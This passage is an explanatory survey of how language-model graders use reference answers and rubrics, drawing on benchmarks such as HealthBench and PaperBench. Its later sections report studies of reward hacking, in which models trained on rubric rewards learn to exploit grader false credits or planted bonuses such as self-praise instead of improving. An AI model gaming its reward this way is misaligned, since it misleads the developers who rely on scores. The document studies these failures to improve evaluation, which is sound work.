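The experiment used about 1,000 questions from each of three collections, NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from a fourth, FreshQA. All the questions have short factual answers. SciQ covers science, many PopQA questions are "who" questions, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan and the swapped one is Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote a sentence giving each answer, and every grader judged both sentences against both references. A sentence counts as correct exactly when it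 matches the reference in the prompt, so the grader only has to compare two names.

In a random swap, the new reference was the answer to another question in the same collection and was of the same type, such as a person or a number. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 proposed a wrong answer that fitted the question, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen graders judged it to be the right answer. They also checked the swaps and the sentences by hand.

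With the original references, most graders were more than 95% accurate. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy nine of the thirteen graders lost. "Thinking" marks models trained to reason at length before they answer.

| Grader | NQ-Open, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
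|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 14.6 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.7 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
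| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 59.8 | 13.2 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected nearly everything, not because it was guessing. On SciQ it accepted only 14% of the sentences that matched the swapped reference, and about the same share of those that gave the original answer. Each sentence contradicted either the reference or what GPT-4o had learned, and one contradiction was usually enough for it to reject the sentence. Qwen 2.5 72B, by contrast, accepted the original answer 77% of the time, even though the reference in its prompt gave a different one.

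Larger graders weren't consistently better at following the reference. Qwen3-30B lost more than Qwen3-4B in every column of the table. GPT-5 lost less than three points in every test, which suggests that the problem is narrower than Lee and colleagues think. They regard it as a fundamental limitation of current graders. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B also did much better than the ordinary one, so training a model to reason before it answers seems to help, although Qwen3-4B still lost 40 points on SciQ with this training.

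#### Why graders ignore it

Lee and colleagues tested whether the errors occur because the reference conflicts with the grader's stored (parametric) knowledge, which is what it learned in training rather than from its prompt. They asked each grader the questions, kept those where its answer differed from the original reference, and used its answer as the new reference. On NQ-Open, the gap between the original and swapped references almost disappeared. Graders can therefore follow a swapped reference when it matches the answer they would have given.

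On questions the grader gets wrong, the original reference is the one that contradicts the grader's answer, so accuracy should have been lower with the original references than with the swapped ones, but it was about the same. Perhaps a grader that gets a question wrong is often unsure, or recognises the right answer when it sees it. The result fits the view that strong, confident knowledge causes the grading errors, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

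Two further results support that view. Every grader tested lost more accuracy when the researchers swapped in famous people (such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man) than when they swapped in obscure ones. On FreshQA, graders ignored the reference most often for facts that never change and least often for facts that change quickly, about which a model has less reason to be certain.

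Better prompts reduced the problem without removing it. The next table shows how many points GPT-4o lost with each prompt.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Instruction to rely solely on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Examples of grading with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
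| Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 |

The explicit instruction helped in all three columns but still left a loss of 34 points on SciQ with random swaps. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible swaps and hurt with random ones, except on PopQA. To see why, Lee and colleagues read 50 cases with random swaps in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the grader had used its own knowledge to override the reference. For the *Jungle Book* question, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, the answer should be Shere Khan, and the sentence naming Bing Russell was therefore wrong.

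### When should a grader overrule the reference?

That reasoning about Shere Khan is factually right, but Lee and colleagues count it as an error because they are testing whether graders follow the reference in their prompt. If accuracy meant agreement with the facts, every verdict under a swapped reference would change from right to wrong or the reverse. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen 2.5 72B would then score 64.9%. GPT-5 would score 4.7%, because it follows references best and so is misled most by wrong ones.

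A grader is wrong to overrule the reference based on its own knowledge when the reference defines what counts as correct or contains information the grader lacks. For example, a question may be about a company's refund policy, a law that differs between regions, or an office whose holder changed after the grader was trained. Some tests also use deliberately counterfactual answers to check whether a model can reason from an unfamiliar premise.

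A grader is right to overrule the reference when the reference is wrong. But the reference contradicts the grader's own answer whichever of them is wrong, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which to trust. Which is more likely to be right depends on how reliable each is.

Suppose a question has one right answer, the reference is right with probability q, and the grader would answer correctly with probability a. If their errors are independent, the probability that only the reference is right is q(1 − a), and the probability that only the grader is right is a(1 − q). The first is larger whenever q is greater than a. So when the two disagree, the grader should trust whichever is right more often.

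If 85% of the reference answers are correct (q = 0.85), which is close to the estimate for Humanity's Last Exam, a grader that can answer half the questions will be wrong where the reference is right on 42.5% of them, and right where the reference is wrong on 7.5%. When the two disagree, the reference is therefore more than five times as likely to be right. For a grader that can answer 95% of the questions, the figures are about 4% and 14%, so the grader is more than three times as likely to be right. A weak grader should therefore nearly always follow the reference. The calculation is less useful if the grader, or a model much like it, also wrote the reference, because the two may then make the same mistakes.

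A grader can grade against the reference and separately report that the reference looks wrong, so that a person can check it. Zhai and colleagues used models in a similar way. If several strong models consistently failed to reach the reference answer, that could prompt another review by experts, who decided which answer was right.

### Valid answers that differ from the reference

A reference can be correct and still mislead the grader if the question has other correct answers. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives an example from a test with ambiguous questions, graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash. One question reads "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The annotators took it to mean who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model took it to be asking for the children's names, a more obvious reading. It made this interpretation clear and answered that they have no names. The grader ignored the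 reference and accepted the answer. In 30 outputs checked by hand, this was the only case where the grader's verdict differed from the reference-based one, and it is hard to call the grader's verdict a mistake.

Even experts can disagree about whether a reference is wrong or just answers a slightly different question. One of the references that Zhai and colleagues corrected was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was what share of the proposals the target would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because small numerical differences arise when the two run on real hardware. The corrected answer is exactly 1, which is the theoretical value. An engineer could reasonably defend the original, so the question should have specified whether it was about theory or real hardware.

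The problem is more serious when many outputs are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues had graders look for errors in news summaries. Showing graders the original article raised their precision, the share of their complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that improvement. A summary leaves out most of an article, so a true detail missing from the reference can look invented.

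The reference summary alone did not help graders. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that a grader flags and the share of sound items that it does not flag, so random guessing would score 0.5. Balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 with neither the reference nor the article. With the article alone, three graders reached 0.775 to 0.795. The article determines which statements are correct in this task, and another summary is a poor substitute for it.

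The remedy depends on the task. For a short factual question, the question writer can list all acceptable answers or reword the question so that only one remains. For an open-ended task, the prompt can tell the grader to consider more than similarity to the reference, as the *RefEval* prompt of Shi and colleagues does. Programs and proofs raise the same difficulty, since a test can reject a correct program and a marking scheme may not cover a valid proof.

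### How many of the references must be right?

Nobody can guarantee that every reference is right, so a developer has to decide whether a set with some errors is still better than none. Let A be the grader's accuracy without a reference, m its accuracy when the reference is right, and w its accuracy when the reference is wrong. If a share p of the references is right, accuracy with references is:

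p × m + (1 − p) × w

The references help if this is greater than A. Assuming that m is greater than w, rearranging gives the break-even share:

p > (A − w) / (m − w)

Suppose a grader's accuracy is m = 0.93 with a right reference and w = 0.40 with a wrong one. We would expect w to be 0.40 if 40% of the outputs were wrong and a wrong reference made the grader reject everything. A grader with an unaided accuracy of 0.76 then needs (0.76 − 0.40) / (0.93 − 0.40) = 68% of the references to be right to do as well with them as without them. With an unaided accuracy of 0.865, it needs 88%.

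| Unaided accuracy | Gain from a right reference | Loss from a wrong reference | Share that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 38% |
| 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 68% |
| 0.865 | 0.065 | 0.465 | 88% |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 94% |

For fixed values of m and w, a stronger grader needs better references because it gains less from a right one and loses more from a wrong one. For a grader with an accuracy of 0.865 without references, one wrong reference cancels the benefit of about seven right ones, compared with about two for a grader at 0.76. A strong grader that could spot wrong references would have a higher w and could tolerate more of them. With w = 0.60 and m = 0.97, the grader at 0.865 would need only 72% of its references to be right. But GPT-5 followed wrong references more faithfully than weaker graders did in the swapped-reference test, which suggests that greater ability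 doesn't always bring a higher w.

Krumdick and colleagues' results allow a rough check with real data. On questions the graders could answer themselves, average kappa was 0.74 with a human reference, 0.56 with none and 0.22 with a wrong one, so the formula gives a break-even share of right references of about 65%. On questions the graders had missed, the figures were 0.57, 0.22 and 0.24 respectively, so even a small share of right references would have helped. Kappas don't average exactly as accuracies do, and the margins of error are between 0.06 and 0.10, but the difference between the two groups is large.

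The audits suggest that these thresholds matter in practice. If 85% of the references are right, as the organisers' estimate for Humanity's Last Exam implies, they would help the grader with a threshold of 0.76 and slightly harm the one with a threshold of 0.865. The MT-Bench references, of which 25 in 40 were sound, would fall below both thresholds. These comparisons are rough because A, m and w vary between tests. A grader's unaided accuracy is likely to be low on very hard questions, which lowers the share of correct references it needs.

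Wrong references also tend to cluster on the hardest questions, so a single average can hide a group of questions on which the references do harm. It is better to estimate the values separately for easy and hard questions. A correct reference that excludes other valid answers should count partly as wrong, since it acts as a wrong reference for every output that gives one of those answers.

Accuracy can also make a wrong reference look less harmful than it is. If 70% of the outputs are wrong, a grader that rejects everything because of a wrong reference still scores 0.70. With m again at 0.93, the grader at 0.76 would then need only 26% of the references to be right, according to the formula. Yet on every question with a wrong reference, the grader would reject all the right outputs, and a model in training would get no reward for answering correctly. A developer who uses the grader for training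 should therefore also compare its false negative rates with and without references.

The share of right references is the easiest of these quantities to estimate, because experts can check a random sample. If 80 out of 100 sampled references are right, the true share is probably between 72% and 88%. In the example, that is enough for the grader at 0.76 but probably too low for the one at 0.865.

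## How do rubrics turn one hard judgement into many small ones?

When many different answers would be acceptable, a rubric can take the place of a reference answer.

### From criteria to a score

An expert writes a rubric by deciding what matters in an answer, wording each point as a criterion that a grader can judge separately, and giving it a weight, which is negative for faults. The grader receives the task, the output and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the output meets that criterion. A program turns the verdicts into a score.

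The table shows a possible rubric for Abigail's lease, applied to an output that gives the right expense but leaves out the unpaid part.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Charges $7,875 to 2023 | 5 | Met |
| Records the unpaid $4,875 as an accrued expense | 3 | Not met |
| Applies the simplified treatment for low-value assets | 2 | Met |
| Records the telephones as an asset on the balance sheet | −4 | Avoided |

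Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the score like this:

score = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

The output meets criteria worth 5 and 2 and avoids a fault worth 4. The absolute weights add up to 14, so the score is 11/14, or 0.79.

Suppose the output mentions that Abigail has paid only $3,000, and the grader treats the accrued expense as implied. This mistake adds 3 points and raises the score to 14/14, so an incomplete answer looks perfect. A wrong verdict changes the score by the criterion's share of the total weight, which is 3/14 or 0.21 here but would be only 0.02 in a rubric with 50 equally weighted criteria. In a long rubric, mistakes in opposite directions also tend to cancel out. But a grader that gives credit too readily will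 inflate the score however long the rubric is.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) uses another rule, taken from the medical test HealthBench. It adds up the points for all criteria that apply to the output, including negative ones, and divides by the largest possible total. The lease output would get 7/10, or 0.70. A blank page would get 0, whereas the first formula would give it 4/14, or 0.29, for avoiding the fault. Scores from the two rules are not comparable, even when the criteria and verdicts are the same.

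Judging each criterion in a separate call is more accurate than giving the grader the whole list, but it costs more. In *RubricEval* (2026), which tests graders on criteria for following instructions, two graders reached a balanced accuracy of 77% and 82% with separate calls, against about 70% for both with the whole list. Reasoning before the verdict added 7 to 9 points. That benefit may not hold for newer graders, since Hisada and colleagues got slightly better results from the 2026 model Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off.

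### When is a criterion easier than an overall verdict?

A criterion directs the grader's attention to one thing and often contains part of the expert's answer. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from physics. The question gives the most probable velocity of the molecules in a gas and the average distance between collisions, and asks for the average time between collisions. The output divides the distance by the velocity and gets 1.88 × 10⁻¹² seconds.

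The output is clear and its arithmetic is correct, so an unaided grader could easily accept it. But the calculation needs the average velocity, which is about 13% higher than the most probable one, and the right answer is about 1.67 × 10⁻¹² seconds. One of the seven criteria is that the output converts the most probable velocity to the average by multiplying by 2/√π. A grader with this criterion can see that the conversion is missing without knowing the physics.

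The same output met the other six criteria, including those on units and clear derivation, and scored 0.77 despite its wrong final answer. Weighted sums allow this because the criteria an output meets make up for those it misses. To limit this, the rubric's author can give the decisive criterion more weight or set a minimum. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an output that meets too few of them.

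Some criteria leave the hard judgement to the grader. HealthBench's instructions to its grader include the sample criterion "Fails to give the user accurate information". To apply it, the grader has to know what is accurate, so the criterion doesn't make the judgement easier. Criteria about clarity, tone or completeness call for a judgement of degree. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash matched the human label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on criteria with a graded scale, where it was usually within one step of the label.

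### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models answer questions about health. *ClinConsensus* gives its size as 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians. The median conversation has 11 criteria. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

The grader, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation and one criterion with its points, and returns a short explanation and a verdict. An output must meet every part of a criterion, though it needn't include every example in a list that begins with "such as". For a criterion with negative points, the instructions tell the grader to decide whether the fault is present, not whether the output is good, because a grader could otherwise easily give the opposite verdict.

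To test the grader, HealthBench's developers collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one output with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, because physicians chose "met" 77% of the time.

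The physicians often disagreed with each other too, which makes the score of 0.709 less modest than it sounds. They split on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had only two graders. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between pairs of physicians and between the model and physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that most of the disagreement among physicians depended on the particular case, and little came from some physicians being stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer conversations might therefore raise agreement, but probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

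These figures come from 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. Most of its criteria apply to only one conversation and may be easier or harder to apply. Hisada and colleagues tested graders on these conversation-specific criteria. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine, had two physicians judge one output for each conversation, and resolved the disagreements. They compared nine grader set-ups with the resulting 997 verdicts, using an F1 measure that also gives equal weight to "met" and "not met".

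Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.851 and Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, scored 0.850. The two physicians scored only 0.756 against each other. That doesn't show the models are better than physicians, because the models were compared with the final verdicts, after discussion had removed many individual mistakes. Against those verdicts, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, though their own votes had helped decide them.

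Qwen applied the physicians' criteria as well as Opus did, even though it scored lower when the models answered the medical questions themselves (0.49 against 0.61). This is encouraging for the use of weak graders. However, Qwen's score for a whole conversation was still off by 0.14 on average, which is a large error when judging a single answer.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics for a much longer task. A model receives one of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference and has to reproduce its experiments, writing all the code from scratch. An expert needs tens of hours to read through one attempt.

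The rubric for each paper is a tree whose top requirement is that the model has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The researchers split this into narrower requirements, and split those again, until they thought an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final criteria in total, with between 69 and 1,963 per tree. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

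The grader marks only the criteria at the ends of the branches, as pass or fail. Each requirement above them gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the final result. Suppose a tree has a code branch with weight 3 and a results branch with weight 1. If the code branch has six equally weighted criteria, each counts for 3/4 × 1/6 = 12.5% of the final score. If the results branch has only one criterion, it counts for 25%, so wrongly passing it raises the final score twice as much as wrongly passing a code criterion, even though the results branch has less weight.

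PaperBench has three kinds of criteria. Code criteria cover whether the program looks correct, execution criteria whether a certain step ran, and result criteria whether the output supports the paper's findings. Before grading, the researchers run the submitted code on a fresh machine so that the grader can read the logs and results. The grader also receives the paper and the files that seem most relevant.

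Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared several graders' verdicts with their own. The table shows each grader's F1 score, averaged over "pass" and "fail".

| Grader | All criteria | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
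| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 2.6% when it tried to reproduce the papers itself, and 8.5% in a set-up that stopped it from finishing early, but it graded other attempts with an F1 of 0.83. This is partly because reproducing a paper requires hours of sustained work, which o3-mini often abandoned, while grading each criterion requires only a short look at a few files.

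The rubric helped GPT-4o-mini much less. The model graded results fairly well, where it could compare an output with a stated finding, but it was barely better than guessing on execution. It had the same expert criteria as o3-mini, so it lacked the ability to follow the code and logs.

A better grader may also need fewer criteria. When Starace and colleagues removed everything below the third level of one rubric tree and had o3-mini grade the broader criteria that remained, the cost fell to a tenth and the final score hardly changed. Other attempts gave unsatisfactory results, so they treat the method as experimental.

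### Small models as rubric graders

Rubrics are expensive to use in training because the grader has to judge every criterion for every output. In August 2026, Xie and colleagues tested whether very small models could do this work. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and obtained a verdict on each criterion in three ways:

- **Written verdict.** The model writes its answer, as an ordinary grader does.
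- **Yes/no probability.** The researchers read off how likely the model is to continue with "Yes" or "No", and take the likelier one.
- **Probe.** While a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the verdict from these numbers. The model itself doesn't change.

GPT-4o supplied both the verdicts used to train the probes and the verdicts used to test all three methods. A person checked 600 of its verdicts on a general set of questions and agreed with about 91%, after weighting. Most disagreements were about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

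The table shows macro-F1 on 300 science questions with two outputs each.

| Model | Written verdict | Yes/no probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The smallest model with a probe did better than the largest model without one. The 1.7B model's written verdicts were far too generous. False credits made up 34% of them and false denials only 4%, which inflates the share of criteria met by about 30 points. In one case, the output named nuclear fusion as the source of a star's energy but didn't explain that fusion converts mass into energy, which the criterion also required. The written verdict was "met", apparently because the topic was right, while the probe's verdict was "not met".

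Xie and colleagues conclude that small models contain useful information about the criteria that they don't express reliably in words. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the probe. They tuned its cut-off between "met" and "not met" on sample data, while the yes/no method used a fixed one. Also, half of the outputs were the data set's reference answers and half came from Qwen3-4B, so a probe could score higher by detecting which was which. When the researchers added outputs from two other models, the 1.7B probe's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, still well above the 0.39 for written verdicts.

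The graders then supplied the reward in training. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each science question, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. GPT-4o graded the trained models on 100 other questions, again with rubrics. The average score was 0.232 before training, 0.643 after training with the 1.7B probe, and 0.594 after training with written verdicts from the 8B model. Grading took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 hours with the 8B model. With only 100 questions, the margins of error for the two trained models overlap, so the time saving is much better established than the difference in quality.

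The 1.7B probe worked better for training than the 4B and 8B probes, although both had agreed slightly better with GPT-4o beforehand. The larger probes led to scores of 0.588 and 0.506, respectively. In a small sample from late in training, the 8B probe gave nearly every output a reward close to 1. The method learns from differences between the four outputs to each question, so it can't learn much when all four get the same reward.

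### What does a higher rubric score show?

This experiment used the rubrics both to reward the model during training and to measure its success afterwards. The rise from 0.232 to 0.643 therefore means that the trained model's outputs meet many more of the criteria, according to GPT-4o. A model can achieve this by answering better, or by learning to include the kinds of statement rubrics reward. It may also get worse in ways the criteria don't cover, as Mahmoud and colleagues found in their own experiments.

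GPT-4o's grading of the outputs also complicates the comparison, because the probe learned from GPT-4o's verdicts and the 8B grader did not. The probe may therefore have trained the model to produce outputs that GPT-4o in particular rates highly. GPT-5 regraded a sample of the outputs and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with a macro-F1 of 0.85, which limits this concern.

Xie and colleagues also provide evidence from outside the rubrics, which is better for this purpose. Members of the team compared outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's output in 72 of 100 cases and the original's in 6. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. So the model did improve, but the GPQA-Diamond gain suggests a smaller improvement in scientific ability than the rubric scores do. Neither check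 compared the probe with the 8B grader.

A rubric score also depends on how well the criteria fit the situation. Hisada and colleagues describe an answer from Claude Opus 5.5 that told a Japanese user with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 under a translated rubric that required Brazilian emergency numbers and 0.84 under the rubric adapted to Japan.

The tests of graders for HealthBench and PaperBench measure whether a grader applies each criterion as an expert would, but not whether it judges the whole output better with a rubric than without one. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison and found that the rubric helped only a little. It used eight collections of texts, including summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to problems, that people had already scored for qualities such as coherence.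 The graders scored the same texts with three prompts. One asked only for a rating of quality, one named the specific quality to rate, and one added a full rubric that defined the quality and described each score.

Across all 34 qualities, more detailed instructions raised the correlation with human scores by at most 4%. The table shows each grader's average correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

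| Grader | General prompt | Named quality | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

GPT-4 Turbo graded as well when the prompt only named the quality as when it described the quality in full. The two smallest models gained 0.05 to 0.06 from the full rubric, but Phi-3 got worse with it. Even with a rubric, neither of the two smallest models came close to GPT-4 Turbo with the general prompt.

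These rubrics were very different from the ones in HealthBench and PaperBench. For example, the lowest score for a story's logic had the description "The story is full of absurd things." That description explains what "logical" means, which most graders already know, but contains nothing about the particular story. A physician's criterion in HealthBench can supply a fact that the grader doesn't know or wouldn't have thought to check.

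*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on a small set of reports, some of them flawed. The graders were Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's small, medium and large models. With no rubric, all three passed every correct report but also passed 75% to 100% of the reports that missed a finding. On a general scale from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%. With six specific checks that people had written, all three passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports.

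With the checks, the graders also caught every flaw, whether they received the checks as a yes-or-no checklist, separate scales or a single paragraph. Splitting the judgement into small steps made little difference here. The graders improved because the checks contained the standard the reports had to meet.

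## What errors do rubrics add, and what happens when a model is trained on them?

A rubric score can be too high for two reasons. The grader may credit a criterion that the output doesn't meet (a false credit), or the rubric may omit something that matters, so the output loses no points for getting it wrong. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that says Paris is the capital of France and lies in Asia, which gets full marks because the rubric asks only for the capital. A better grader gives fewer false credits, but as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, no grader can apply a criterion that the rubric doesn't contain.

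Both faults do more harm in training than in testing, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely regardless of why they scored well. Suppose 5% of the outputs earn a criterion's points by meeting it and another 5% earn them by merely mentioning the topic. Training reinforces both equally, and if mentioning the topic is easier, that habit will probably spread faster. Similarly, if longer answers earn more points and the rubric omits a penalty for padding, the model learns to write long answers. When the reward rises in these ways without the outputs improving, researchers call it reward hacking.

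Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known fault to the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on rubric scores and added 0.5 to the reward whenever an output had one particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the feature became increasingly common in the model's outputs, while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This began between step 68 and step 478 of training, and earlier for features that already tended to appear in good outputs. Training on medical questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

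### Measuring false credits

The mistakes graders make on their own are subtler than a planted bonus. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these mistakes by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. They trained it twice in each domain, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. As the reference, they used a panel of three leading models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which applied the same rubrics to the same outputs but had no influence on training.

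The researchers chose the two training graders by comparing several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The table gives percentages of all verdicts, so the three figures for each domain add up to 100.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, medicine | False credits, science | False denials, medicine | False denials, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
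| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

They chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, as the strong one.

Raw agreement makes the weaker graders look better than they are. The panel credited the untrained model with only about 25% of the rubric points in medicine and 30% in science, so a grader that rejected everything would agree with the panel roughly 75% of the time in medicine and 70% in science. GPT-4o-mini agreed only slightly more often than that, and Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed less often. Qwen rarely denied credit wrongly, but it must have credited nearly half of the criteria that the outputs didn't meet.

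During training, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the model's outputs to 300 test questions every 25 steps. They looked at the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated how many of these the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

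If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected, which keeps the estimate conservative.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

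A starting rate of 39% is compatible with a grader that agrees with the panel 83% of the time, because most criteria go unmet and even a modest number of false credits therefore makes up a large part of all credits. If the panel credits 25% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini would credit about 25 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 28.5%. False credits are 10.3 of those 28.5 points, or 36%.

The exploitation rate can rise because the grader gives more false credits or because the model makes fewer real gains. When the model was trained with the weak medical grader, the panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped rising, while the training grader's score kept climbing. Its HealthBench score, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain. In medicine,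 the exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model doesn't solve the problem.

### Three recurring mistakes

The four training runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations for each false credit and described in one sentence what the training grader had failed to check. The researchers sorted these descriptions into three types of mistake.

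As an invented example, suppose someone with kidney disease asks what to take for a headache. The output reads: "Take paracetamol rather than ibuprofen, and see a doctor if the headache doesn't go away." A careless grader could credit it with three criteria that it doesn't meet:

- *Part of a compound criterion* (36% of cases). The answer should recommend paracetamol and give the maximum daily dose. The output recommends paracetamol but gives no dose.
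- *Implied content* (35%). The answer should explain that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys further. The output advises against ibuprofen, and the grader supplies the reason itself.
- *Loose matching* (29%). The answer should say that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care. The output also mentions seeing a doctor, but in a different situation and with less urgency.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the mistakes reflect basic limits of rubric grading. Their method can't fully support that conclusion, because they told GPT-5.4 in the prompt that the training grader was wrong, so it would have produced a similar description even when the panel was wrong instead.

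Other work reports similar mistakes, even by strong graders. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), one criterion required a programmer to merge repetitive tests. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, gave credit because it saw some merged tests and overlooked others that were still repetitive. Vague criteria make such mistakes more likely. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a cautious answer that got full credit on an underspecified criterion without answering the question. Rubric writers therefore have reason to split compound criteria and state exactly what the output must contain.

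### When to stop training

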